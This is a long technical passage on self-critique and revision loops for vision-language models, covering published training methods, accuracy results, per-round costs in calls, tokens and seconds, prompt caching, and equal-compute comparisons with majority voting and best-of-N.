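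Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Reflection*, trained LLaVA-1.5 for a loop called RePer. They had the model write eight captions for each image, scored them, and arranged selected captions from worst to best as a dialogue with feedback after each one. For every caption, training maximises

s · log p + 10 · (1 − s) · log(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of writing the caption and s is the caption's score on a scale from 0 to 1. A high-scoring caption becomes more probable and a low-scoring one less. This matters because the dialogue opens with a bad caption, and a model that simply imitated it would learn to make the mistake before correcting it.

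When the trained model is used, a separate model called LLaVA-Critic provides the feedback. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 54.29 on its draft, 54.68 after one round and 54.73 after two. Without the training, it scored 51.22, 52.25 and 53.85, so the trained model's draft scored higher than the untrained model's second revision. With GPT-4o, a stronger critic, the trained model gained 1.12 points in the first round and 0.14 in the second. Its captions were also fuller than the original model's, with recall rising from 43.8% to 49.1%, but precision fell from 66.3% to 64.7%.

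The revision loop contributed most in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, 2026). In one of the paper's tasks, the model plans a route through a maze, and a program draws the route on the map and returns the picture. The model can then propose another route or stop. Because the model decides when to stop, the gains don't depend on an answer key.

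The VRRL method rewards a correct final answer and gives partial credit for getting closer. It also includes two measures to teach the model to recover from errors. It updates the model only from a randomly chosen turn onwards, so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce earlier mistakes. It also saves failed attempts and has the model resume from them.

Tang and colleagues trained models on small mazes and tested them on larger ones. Revision added 13.6 points for the smaller model and 23.0 for the larger one. The models averaged about 1.4 and 2.6 revisions, so each revision added roughly nine or ten points. Subtracting the total gains puts their initial drafts at 25.6% and 29.2%, below the 29.0% and 34.0% scored by models trained with reinforcement learning to answer once. When the reward covered only the final answer, the trained models stopped revising.

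A maze suits this method because checking a route is easier than planning one. If the drawn line crosses a hole, the route is wrong. A slightly misplaced box is harder to spot, which may be one reason the reinforcement learning for box refinement described earlier never improved on the model's first answer.

In the other task, the model had to point to an item in a table or chart, and training mattered more than repetition. On unfamiliar kinds of images and questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 8.8% before training, with or without reflection. Training it to answer in a single attempt raised the score to 70.2%, and VRRL reached 78.4%. Tang and colleagues note that their method needs visual feedback, which is hard to get for open-ended questions about real photographs. A counting system could make such feedback possible by asking for the position of each object, which can be drawn on the photograph,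 instead of only a total.

### Correcting phrases during writing or only in training

REVERSE, the system in *Generate, but Verify*, corrects a description while the model is writing it. Wu and colleagues trained VLMs on 1.3 million examples in which markers label phrases as supported or unsupported by the image. As the trained model writes, a program monitors the probability of the "unsupported" marker at the end of each phrase. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the program goes back to the last supported phrase and has the model try again with more randomness and a hint about the suspect words. If several attempts fail, it goes back to the start of the sentence. If attempts from there also fail, it returns the text with a warning.

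The threshold has a large effect on what the description leaves out. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, a captioning test:

| Version | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real content covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.003 | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.0003 | 10.2% | 26.9% |

REVERSE's looser threshold removed some hallucinations without losing coverage. The stricter one achieved its low hallucination rate partly by cutting coverage almost in half. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the hallucination rate fell only from 35.9% to 34.4%. REVERSE also checks only phrases that the model writes, so it can't flag an object that the description leaves out, such as a car behind a van.

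Preference training on corrected answers moves critique and revision from inference to training. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) started with 8,386 pairs, each containing a hallucinated answer and a corrected one. Two commercial VLMs checked whether the correction was better, and a pair passed if either approved. LLaVA-1.5-7B attempted to repair 473 of the 568 corrections that failed, and a third model approved 244 of the repairs. The study then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer the corrected answers, requiring a stronger preference for the correction when the hallucination was more severe.

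On a test of object hallucinations, the error rate fell from 53.0% to 36.0%, with no extra calls when the model is in use. Ordinary preference training on the unchecked pairs reached 37.7%, so the checking, repairs and severity margin added little. F1 on the hardest POPE questions went from 84.2 to 83.9, and coverage on AMBER fell from 51.7% to 49.6%. The model seems to have become more cautious in its descriptions without getting better at recognising objects. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

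### Matching the remedy to the error

Before adding a tool or a second model, it helps to know what kind of error the drafts contain. A builder can take a sample of wrong answers and ask each question again with one addition, such as an enlarged crop of the right area, a correct list of object positions or a missing fact. The addition that corrects the most answers indicates what to add to the loop.

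| Error | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small detail | A crop from the original image at full resolution | The crop shows the wrong area, or the model reads the expected object into it |
| Wrong object in a short answer | A detector, with a separate verdict on each claim | The detector misses the object or uses a different definition |
| Wrong object in a long description | Preference training or REVERSE | The description loses real details |
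| Count | Object outlines, counted by a program | Hidden objects and duplicates |
| Missing knowledge | A text search or a model that knows the fact | The critic has the same gap |

For small details, training is a poor substitute for a better view of the image. Wei and colleagues, for example, trained only the language model, so their training couldn't recover detail that the unchanged vision encoder had lost. Removing the enlarged crops from Kestrel lowered its total MME score from 760 to 740, a loss of 20 of the 28 points it had gained over the draft.

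A detector helps most with counting, because a program can count the objects it detects. When the detector and the VLM disagree, the safest course is to number the detector's outlines on the image and ask the VLM which objects are missing or counted twice. The VLM can then look for objects the detector missed, such as a half-hidden car.

If a model lacks a fact that the image doesn't show, looking at the image again won't help, and the model needs another source. In one of Critic-V's examples, the model answers that Portland is the capital of Oregon and the critic corrects this to Salem, which doesn't require an image. Sherlock's three rounds of self-correction added only 0.4 points on MMMU, a set of questions that draws on specialist subjects, compared with 2.5 points on a test of visual illusions and hallucinations.

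## The cost of each round in calls, tokens and seconds

Detectors, extra crops and second critics add work to a round, but even the plain loop multiplies the calls, money and waiting time an answer takes. These three can grow at quite different rates.

### Counting calls

A loop with a critique, a revision and a decision in every round makes one call for the draft and three for each round. For T rounds, that gives

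calls = 1 + 3T

or ten calls for three rounds. If the loop can stop early, this is only the maximum. To find the average number of rounds, add up the share of questions that reach each one. In the uncertainty-guided cropping loop described earlier, 35% of questions had converged after round one and 68% by round two. With those shares, every question runs the first round, 65% run the second and 32% run the third:

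average rounds = 1 + 0.65 + 0.32 = 1.97

average calls = 1 + 3 × 1.97 ≈ 6.9

The number of calls per question varies widely around the average. About a third of the questions take four calls, a third take seven and a third take all ten. A service that promises to answer 95% of requests within a certain time therefore has to plan for ten calls.

The number of calls also depends on where the loop can stop. Volcano needs at least four calls, but the prompt sequence for the car park photograph takes two if the draft passes the critique and five if the first round runs in full. With the critic from the 400-draft example, which accepted 330 drafts, one round of that sequence would average about 2.5 calls.

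Published call counts can omit some calls. Yang and colleagues report 2.57 to 4.04 calls per question for H-GIVR, with open-ended questions usually needing more than multiple-choice ones. But H-GIVR needs at least three calls, one to describe the image and two to produce matching answers. The lowest figure must therefore exclude the descriptions, and including them would raise it to about four.

By contrast, MirageCheck's steps add up to at most five calls, including the first check, but the implementation by Jin and colleagues averaged 9.17 requests. It is therefore safer to count calls from a request log than from a diagram of the method.

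### What each call uses

In a call, the model encodes the image, reads the input and writes the output. Every call that includes the image repeats the first two steps unless the server can reuse earlier work. Reading is much faster per token than writing, because the model processes all the input tokens together but needs a separate pass for each output token.

Commercial providers charge for tokens. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Vision* guide gave this rule for its Claude models, with both divisions rounded up:

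visual tokens = (width / 28) × (height / 28)

A photograph of 1000×1000 pixels uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. The guide priced input for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, at $1 per million tokens, and Anthropic listed the model's output at $5 per million in June 2026.

Suppose the car park photograph is this size. Each prompt contains 100 tokens of instructions and question, each answer is 60 tokens, the critique is 150 and the decision is one token. The server takes 0.1 seconds to encode the image, processes 5,000 input tokens per second and generates 50 output tokens per second. These speeds are illustrative, and real ones vary widely.

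| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price per 1,000 questions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 1,396 | 60 | $1.70 | 1.6 |
| Critique | 1,456 | 150 | $2.21 | 3.4 |
| Revision | 1,606 | 60 | $1.91 | 1.6 |
| Decision | 1,516 | 1 | $1.52 | 0.4 |

One round costs $5.63 per thousand questions and takes 5.4 seconds. Input, mostly the image, accounts for 81% of the price, so using a smaller image mainly saves money. Generating text, mostly the critique, accounts for 78% of the time, so a shorter critique mainly saves time. Three rounds cost $18.60 per thousand questions and take 17.9 seconds, both about eleven times the figures for the draft alone.

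These proportions change when a model reasons at length before answering. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) reports a text-only test in which three iterations of Self-Refine used an average of 64,381 tokens per question on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. That is about fifty times as many tokens as the photograph uses. If a VLM writes even a tenth of that in a loop, the image accounts for only a minor part of the cost.

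Large images can be expensive on models that accept them at higher resolution. According to Anthropic's November 2026 figures, a 3840×2160 photograph uses 4,784 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 and costs $19.14 per thousand images. Sending it in all ten calls would cost $191 per thousand questions, not counting text. OpenAI's prices were similar for images of ordinary size. In August 2026, its *Image input token and cost calculator* gave 1,229 tokens per 1024×1024 image and about $4.92 per thousand images, compared with $5.18 per thousand 1000×1000 images on Opus 5.5.

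Shrinking the image saves tokens but can remove detail needed for the critique. In an example from September 2026, OpenAI describes a 6000×6000 image that would take 35,344 patches at its original size, which is over the limit. The "high" detail setting reduces it to 2,500 patches. Each patch then covers a square about 120 pixels wide in the original, so a small car in an aerial photograph could fit inside one patch. A full-resolution crop of the doubtful area is often a better use of tokens. Under Anthropic's rule, a 400×400 crop takes 225 tokens.

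### Reusing the image between calls

Much of the input is the same in every call, so the server can store the vectors it computed for that part and use them again. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* offers to keep them for five minutes or an hour. In June 2026, storing input for five minutes cost 1.25 times the normal input price, storing it for an hour cost twice the normal price, and each reuse cost a tenth of it. If n calls share an image and the server keeps it for five minutes, the image costs

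1.25 + 0.1 × (n − 1)

times its normal price for one call. Four calls cost 1.55 instead of 4, and ten cost 2.15 instead of 10. The discount varies by model, and an undated guide from the software vendor Respan puts reuse on Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the input price.

The saving in time is smaller. In the example, encoding and reading the photograph takes about 0.36 seconds per call. Skipping that work in all three calls would shorten the round by 1.1 seconds, or a fifth.

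Caching works only for the beginning of a request, which must match the stored version exactly from the first token. Anthropic warns that any change means recomputing everything after it. The image and the question should therefore come before the instructions for each step. If the critic's own instructions come before the image, the server has to process the image again.

A continued conversation can reuse everything up to the newest message, while a new one can reuse only the opening it shares with an earlier request. In a short exchange about one photograph, that opening is most of the input, so starting a new conversation loses little of the saving. A new crop can't be reused because no earlier request contained it. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* page, which covers Claude models on Google's service, likewise requires identical text and images. At the June 2026 rates, a new 400×400 crop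 would cost more (225 tokens at full price) than reusing the whole photograph (equivalent to 130 tokens at full price).

Short requests may not qualify for caching. The unofficial Claude Skills Guide's *Claude Prompt Caching API Guide (2026)* lists a minimum of 4,096 tokens for Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic limits a single image on that model to 1,568 tokens. If that minimum is right, Anthropic would charge full price for the photograph in every call of the car park loop.

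### Which steps can run together

Each round consists of a critique, a revision and a decision, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Three rounds therefore take ten sequential steps, including the initial draft, however many processors are available. *CoRefine* (2026) contrasts this with sampling independent answers, as for a majority vote, where a server can process the samples as a batch.

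Some work within a round can run in parallel. Making the decision in both orders raises the maximum for three rounds from 10 calls to 13, but the two decision calls can run together, so there are still ten sequential steps. Questions about several crops, or separate checks of each claim, can also run together, so they take roughly as long as the slowest one rather than all of them added up.

Running requests in parallel adds relatively little time because generation speed usually depends on how fast the hardware can move the model's weights through memory, and several requests can share each pass over the weights. ARMOR, the robot-failure system in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, makes several attempts at once in each round, which takes more memory but no more time. One round raised memory use from 3.48 to 5.84 GB on each of eight GPUs.

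### Measured times

| System | Hardware | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano (2023) | A100 | 2.7 s | 5.8 s on average, up to three rounds |
| Uncertainty-guided crops (2025) | A100 | 3 s | 8 s, two rounds |
| ARMOR (2026) | Eight A100s | 7.95 s | 9.30, 10.50 and 10.95 s after one, two and three rounds |
| Kestrel (2026) | A100 | 0.78 s | 18.75 s on average, up to three rounds |

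Volcano can make ten calls, but Lee and colleagues found that it took only 2.1 times as long as LLaVA-1.5, the model it was built from. Early stopping explains only part of this, because even the shortest run has four calls, which would take 10.8 seconds at 2.7 seconds each.

The later calls must therefore have been much shorter. If Volcano's draft took as long as an answer from LLaVA-1.5, the remaining 3.1 seconds covered at least three calls, which averaged about a second each at most. The model outputs only one letter in the decision call and processes just 576 visual tokens per image. A loop with long critiques, or one that rarely stops after round one, would take considerably more than twice as long as its draft.

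Sanogo and Ardiccioni estimate that their cropping loop needs eight times the computation of a direct answer. They count one draft, three sampled answers for the uncertainty score and two crops in each of two rounds. But the time rose only from 3 to 8 seconds, a factor of 2.7. Batch processing could explain the smaller rise, but they list it as future work, so the most likely reason is that answers to narrow questions about crops are short. Their best accuracy came from three rounds, which would need at least two more crops than they counted. Elsewhere they give the overhead as fivefold.

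Added seconds are a better figure to compare than ratios, because users notice the extra seconds and a ratio depends heavily on how long the baseline takes. ARMOR's first round added 1.35 seconds to a slow initial answer, an increase of 17%. Its rounds are also simpler, because the model predicts the result and explanation again without a separate critique or decision. Kestrel takes 24 times as long as its baseline in total, partly because the baseline is a yes/no answer that takes less than a second.

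The slowest requests take much longer than average. In Kestrel, 45% of questions finished after one round, 50% after two and 5% after three. Adding up the average times for the draft and each round gives about 13, 21 and 28 seconds for these groups.

The spread is wider in *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026), which describes a system that generates an image and then refines it. The first image takes 20 to 25 seconds and each refinement takes another 25 to 35. On one test, 45% of prompts needed no refinement, but 15% needed three or more and would take at least 95 seconds each. Question answering is usually faster, but early stopping also makes some questions take much longer than others.

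Correcting one phrase can take less computation than rewriting the whole answer. REVERSE goes back to the last supported phrase, so the server can reuse what it computed up to that point. In Wu and colleagues' test, it went back at least once for 63% of 1,004 captions. They allow up to 50 attempts, so an interactive system would need a lower limit. They describe the overhead as minimal but support this with counts of corrections instead of seconds.

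### The cost of a net corrected answer

Dividing the calls in a round by its net gain gives the price of each extra right answer:

calls per net corrected answer = calls per question / (share corrected − share spoiled)

In the constant-rate example from the section on calculating accuracy, the three rounds raise accuracy by about 2.5, 1.9 and 1.4 points respectively. Each round takes 3,000 calls for 1,000 questions. The table uses the unrounded gains and the Haiku 4.5 prices given above.

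| Round | Net corrected answers | Calls for each | Price for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 120 | $0.23 |
| 2 | 18.75 | 160 | $0.30 |
| 3 | 14.06 | 213 | $0.40 |

Each round takes a third more calls per net correction than the one before, because the gain shrinks by a quarter while the number of calls stays the same. If two thirds of the initial errors are unfixable, as in the earlier variation where the model can still recover answers it has spoiled, the second and third rounds take about 340 and 980 calls per net correction. The first round still takes 120, so that figure is little help in deciding whether to run another.

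Stopping when the critic approves an answer can greatly reduce the number of calls in the first round. With the same error rates as before, the critic would reject 190 of the 1,000 drafts. The loop would then make 1,000 critique calls and 380 calls for revisions and decisions, or about 55 calls for each of the 25 net corrections. The later gains in the table wouldn't apply to this loop, because it would never return to the wrong drafts that the critic accepted.

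These ratios are also very uncertain in small tests. In the 400-draft example, the round corrected 20 answers and spoiled 15, so at three calls per draft it would take 240 calls per net correction. But the 95% margin of error on the net gain of five is about twelve answers either way. The true figure could be as low as 70 calls, or the round could be spoiling more answers than it corrects.

Kestrel's published times allow the same calculation with real data. Mao and colleagues give the number of questions that reached each round and the average time they took:

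| Round | Questions | Seconds each | GPU hours | Change in right answers | GPU minutes per net correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 12.00 | 30.0 | +172 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 4,978 | 8.54 | 11.8 | +15 | 47 |
| 3 | 477 | 7.12 | 0.9 | −10 | – |

A net correction took more than four times as much GPU time in the second round as in the first. Mao and colleagues' figures support a cap of one round, or two if an extra right answer is worth 47 minutes of GPU time, although they call a cap of three a practical balance between performance and efficiency.

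### An interactive assistant

At the speeds in the car park example, a user would wait 1.6 seconds for the draft alone and 7 seconds with one full round. A loop of up to three rounds, with the convergence shares above, would take 12.3 seconds on average, and about a third of users would wait 17.9 seconds. Users would collectively wait an extra 3.6 minutes for each net correction in the first round and 6.4 minutes for each one in the third.

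At these speeds, more than one round would be hard to justify for most everyday questions. The easiest way to make that round faster is to shorten the critique. Cutting it from 150 tokens to 50 would save 2 seconds, for a total of 5 seconds, though the shorter critique would still need to catch the same errors. The assistant also needs a time limit, after which it returns the last answer that passed a decision instead of waiting for the current round to finish.

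Another option is to show the draft immediately and run a round while the user reads it. This hides the delay, but it also lets the user see the loop's mistakes. In the example, the first round corrects 60 wrong answers and makes 35 right answers wrong, so 37% of these 95 changes would be for the worse. A builder should therefore require stronger evidence before changing an answer that the user may already have acted on.

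### An overnight batch job

When nobody is waiting for an answer, money and the deadline matter more. At the Haiku 4.5 prices above, answering one question about each of 100,000 photographs would cost $170 for the drafts alone, $733 with one round and $1,860 with three, before any batch discount. If correcting a wrong record by hand costs a dollar, all three rounds pay for themselves under constant rates. With the unfixable errors, the third round costs $1.84 per net correction, which is more than correcting the record by hand.

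A batch job can draft all the answers together, but it still has to run the steps in order, since each critique needs a finished draft. If the job submits each step as one batch and each batch takes an hour, one round finishes in four hours and three rounds in ten. Three rounds might therefore miss a morning deadline even if the total computation is affordable.

Caching is less reliable here as well. Third-party notes by spinchange put the share of batch requests that find their stored input at 30% to 98%, and recommend the one-hour option. Storing for an hour costs twice the input price, so if h is the share of later calls that find the image and every miss stores it again, each later call pays

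0.1h + 2(1 − h)

times the normal price for the image. This is below 1 only if h is above about 53%. Caching at the bottom of the quoted range would therefore cost more than sending the photographs normally. Each photograph also has to reach its next step within the hour, so processing smaller groups of photographs through the whole loop may work better than finishing each step for the entire collection.

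Running Kestrel's 9,000 questions one at a time on a single A100 takes about two hours for the drafts and about 47 hours for the full loop. Finishing the full loop overnight would require several GPUs, more parallel processing, or a way to select the drafts most likely to be wrong and run the loop only on those.

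## Testing the loop against other uses of the same compute

At the prices in the car park example, a draft and three rounds cost about as much as eleven independent drafts. Beating a single draft is therefore a low bar for the loop, because the same money might buy a larger gain in some other way. Wan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Foundation Models*, a survey of such methods, define the choice as

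best procedure = the one with the highest expected quality, subject to cost ≤ budget

Their definition holds the model fixed, but a builder can often change the model too.

### The alternatives

In a majority vote, the model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a program returns the most common answer. The model can generate these answers in parallel, so eleven of them might take little longer than a single draft.

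Voting helps when the errors vary from one attempt to the next. If each answer to a yes/no question has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. But suppose the model misses the car behind the van on 80% of its attempts and answers "six" instead of "seven". Taking the majority of five attempts then raises the rate of this error from 80% to 94%.

Best-of-N also starts with several answers, but a checker scores them or picks one. It can select a correct answer that appears in only one sample, if the checker identifies it as correct. If the checker is the same model that wrote the answers, it may accept its own mistakes, as the medical VLMs did.

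The model can also use the extra tokens for one longer answer if it is prompted to reason step by step or if the builder raises its reasoning-effort setting.

The same money could instead buy a single answer from a stronger model. At the prices given earlier, sending a thousand 1000×1000 photographs to Claude Opus 5.5 costs $5.18, while a draft and one round of critique and revision on the much smaller Haiku 4.5 cost $7.34 per thousand questions. The difference leaves $2.16 per thousand questions for the text of Opus's questions and answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports that researchers have compared cheap models given extra compute with a stronger model answering once only in narrow settings, so builders may have to run this comparison themselves.

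### Self-refinement, voting and best-of-N on the same questions

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour et al.) compares most of these options on MathVista (visual mathematics) and MMMU (college-level questions with images). The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Method | Qwen, MathVista | Gemini, MathVista | Qwen, MMMU | Gemini, MMMU |
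|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 68.25% | 80.09% | 36.7% | 61.0% |
| One step-by-step answer | 69.67% | 84.83% | 38.1% | 61.4% |
| Majority vote of five | 79.62% | 84.36% | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| Best of five | 75.36% | 85.78% | 47.1% | 67.6% |
| Self-refinement, up to three rounds | 67.77% | 89.57% | 37.6% | 67.6% |

The paper doesn't give the number of MathVista questions, but all its percentages fit a subset of 211. If that is the size, Qwen got only one fewer question right with self-refinement than without it, which is no evidence of harm. Majority voting got 25 more questions right than self-refinement did, which is stronger evidence against the loop.

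Gemini answered 20 more questions correctly with self-refinement than with a direct answer. Step-by-step prompting gained ten with a single call, so self-refinement's advantage over it is about half its advantage over the direct answer. Self-refinement also beat best-of-five by eight questions on MathVista and tied with it on MMMU. Most of the MMMU percentages are consistent with a total of 210 questions.

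The two methods didn't have equal budgets. Voting used five calls, while three rounds of self-refinement can take seven, and Ahmadpour and colleagues don't report the average. Because the loop may have used more calls, its loss to voting with Qwen is stronger evidence against it, and its result with Gemini is less impressive.

Ahmadpour and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at criticising and improving their own answers. The commercial models they tested benefited and the open ones mostly didn't, but starting accuracy doesn't explain the split. GPT-4o mini started below Qwen on MathVista and gained 8.5 points from self-refinement, and Claude 3 Haiku started below Qwen on MMMU and gained 10.5. The commercial models may have followed the critique and revision instructions better, though the study doesn't test this. For both GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, best-of-five did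 about as well as the loop.

On MMMU, a builder with access to Gemini, the stronger model, would also have done better to have it answer each question once than to use it to check Qwen's answers. Qwen's best score, 47.1%, came from best-of-five with Gemini as the checker, while Gemini scored 61.0% with one direct answer.

The paper says that on MMBench, which mostly tests perception, self-refinement can do slightly better than voting on tasks such as reading text, because the model looks at the image again. Its MMBench tables don't support this claim because they leave out self-refinement. They do show that majority voting raised Qwen's total over the 20 categories from 132 to 140 out of 162.

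Newer models have superseded all of these. The results are still a useful example of how the best method can differ between models on the same questions, but they are a poor guide to how a loop would affect a current model.

### Counting answers or choosing among them

In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu and colleagues tested whether a VLM can choose among its own answers better than a simple count can. Each model answered each of 754 GeoQA geometry questions four times. Then either a program returned the most common answer, or the model read all four and picked the best, with or without the diagram. All the models below except Qwen2-VL-2B had extra reinforcement learning for reasoning.

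| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Model's choice, with diagram | Model's choice, without diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.0% | 16.3% | 15.6% |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 30.2% | 28.9% | 28.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% | 43.9% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 46.4% | 27.5% | 31.6% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 52.1% | 44.3% | 46.2% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 61.9% | 59.9% | 59.8% |

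The paper's general claim is that voting consistently wins. Qwen2-VL-2B and R1-VL-7B are exceptions here, but voting lost by only two or three questions. It won every comparison with eight samples and every comparison on MathVista. It also used less compute, since it didn't need the extra call to choose an answer.

VLAA-Thinker-3B's fall to 27.5% probably overstates how badly it judges answers. Wu and colleagues report that the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again when prompted to choose from the list. That is partly a failure to follow instructions, and a different prompt might reduce it.

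The second claim, that models check better without the image, has weaker support. Across both question sets and both sample sizes, hiding the image from the five models trained with reinforcement learning helped in ten of 20 comparisons, hurt in nine and made no difference in one. On MathVista with four samples, it lowered VLAA-Thinker-7B's score from 65.5% to 58.2%. The results suggest that the models make poor use of the image when checking, but not that builders should remove it.

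The "aha moments" in the paper's title are passages in which a model backtracks or checks its work while reasoning. Wu and colleagues conclude that these don't improve accuracy. Yet for three of the five models, answers containing such a passage were two to five points more accurate than that model's best overall score with four samples. The checking may not have caused this difference, because a model might check itself more often on questions it can solve.

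*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on text-only mathematics, comparing two ways to pick from the same eight answers by a Qwen2.5 model: letting the model choose, or taking the most common answer. Voting was 5.3 to 17.3 points better for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 1.3 to 2.0 points better for the 7-billion-parameter model, a difference that could be chance. Larger models may therefore be able to match a vote, but this isn't yet a reason to replace voting.

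Mirzaei also compared three rounds of Self-Refine with a majority vote that generated the same number of tokens. Self-Refine scored 3.6 to 6.3 points lower in all six combinations of model and question set. In five of the six, it was exactly as accurate as a single step-by-step answer, despite using several times as many tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) likewise found little benefit for the weakest text models or for those already near the maximum score. Models in between gained more, but not much for the number of tokens used.

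*Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, 2026) reports a larger test with images, using 4,651 multiple-choice exam questions in eleven languages. It tested whether a critic could improve on a vote among eight answers without a revision loop. The critic rescored only the questions where fewer than five of the eight answers agreed. With Qwen3.5-4B as both writer and critic, the critic corrected 37 wrong answers but made 59 correct ones wrong. A separately trained scoring model corrected 51 and made 55 wrong.

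Changing the model helped far more. Qwen3.5-4B scored 69.7% with one step-by-step answer, while the older and larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.4% with a vote over eight answers. When both models voted at the same settings, Qwen3.5-4B scored 11.4 points higher.

### More reasoning on visual errors

Current models still make visual errors that more reasoning rarely fixes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people can answer, running each question six times. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving the image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way something pointed.

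The researchers grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly in each of four runs. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved this score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 on vision. The average length of its reasoning grew from 29 tokens per question to 6,616. Across all 18 models, more effort added an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1% to 47.9% at higher effort, although the margins of error are wide.

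Kelly and colleagues didn't test a critique-and-revision loop, but a loop that only adds text about the same image has a similar problem. A critique might still direct the model to a detail that ordinary reasoning misses.

The loop also has little left to correct, since the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To raise accuracy from 97%, a loop has to correct wrong answers at more than 32 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. The questions were selected from those that earlier models had failed, and many of the images are synthetic, so these figures don't carry over directly to a builder's own photographs.

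Voting wouldn't eliminate the models' shortfall on the combined score either. Roughly half of it came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. The rest came from questions that a model sometimes got right, where a vote helps if the right answer is the most common one.

Harder perception tests have more of these persistent errors. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models got the same 16.0% of questions wrong in all three runs, including 61.8% of the counting questions. Voting across different models may not help much, because they often fail for the same reason. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, on a typical task that at least five of them failed, 80% of the failures had the same cause. Correcting errors like these probably takes new evidence.

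Extra compute can help when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. In *OMIBench* (2026), a test of olympiad problems with several images each, accuracy rose almost steadily as the limit on reasoning went from 512 to 16,384 tokens. It also rose with the number of votes.

A few revision systems beat parallel sampling. On HMMT25, a text-only mathematics competition, *CoRefine*, which uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop, scored 11.7 points higher than a majority vote over 20 samples with nearly the same number of tokens. In *UniT* (2026), a model that generates and refines images as it reasons did better with refinement than with best-of-N at an equal number of generated images. That task may suit revision better than question answering, because each attempt produces a picture that the model can inspect. Neither result involves a VLM rereading a photograph, but they are reason enough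 to run the comparison before rejecting a loop.

### Running an equal-compute comparison

The procedure below follows Mirzaei's design, with changes for images.

1. **Set aside the test images**, as for choosing a stopping rule, and fix the prompts, the cap on rounds and the rule itself before the test.
2. **Run the loop and measure its cost.** Include every critique, decision and failed call. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, but input makes up most of the price in the car park example, so price or GPU time is a better measure for images.
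3. **Match the alternatives to that cost.** In the example, a draft and one round cost as much as 4.3 drafts, so the fair rival is a vote of four or five. Collect 16 sampled answers per question, and a program can work out votes of any size up to 16 without new calls. For best-of-N, include the checker's calls in the cost.
4. **Give every method a fair prompt and enough room to answer.** Add a single answer from the best one-pass prompt, and one from a stronger model if its price fits the budget.
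5. **Log every answer**, including the individual samples, with the cost and time of each call.
6. **Compare the methods question by question.** Count the answers that the loop gets right and the alternative gets wrong, then count the reverse.

Step 4 can easily decide the result. In Baxevanakis and Yang's first runs with Qwen3.5-4B, each answer had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and on 18.4% of the questions none of the eight samples reached a readable answer. Doubling the limit raised accuracy by 3.7 points, while doubling the number of samples raised it by only 0.15. A loop could look better than a vote just because its later calls give the model more tokens to finish its answer.

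The log in step 5 also lets you measure the vote's oracle gap and test a checker on exactly the answers that went into the vote.

The two counts in step 6 show how a loop needs to change. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), one round of revision on school mathematics corrected five answers and broke one. On programming tasks, the same method corrected four and broke 51. It corrected about the same number in both cases, so the programming loop mainly needed to leave working programs alone. A confidence check that skipped the revision on 163 of the 164 tasks restored the original accuracy.

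### A paired test

The two counts are also enough to test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Questions on which both methods are right, or both are wrong, don't favour either one. If the methods were equally good, each remaining question would be like a coin toss, which gives

z = (corrected − broken) / √(corrected + broken)

This is McNemar's test. If there were no real difference, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

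The earlier worked example compares one round with the draft on 1,000 questions. The round corrects 60 answers and breaks 35, so

z = (60 − 35) / √95 ≈ 2.6

A difference this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the gain of 2.5 points is probably real. On 96 questions, the size of MMHal-Bench, the same rates would give about 5.8 corrections and 3.4 broken answers:

z = (5.76 − 3.36) / √9.12 ≈ 0.8

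Chance would produce a difference at least that large about two times in five. The loop is equally good in both cases, but the smaller test can't show it. A builder needs about 1,200 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this gain.

With small counts like these, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer than the formula. Counting each question only once also matters. If a builder asks ten questions about each photograph, the answers aren't independent, and the test will overstate the evidence.

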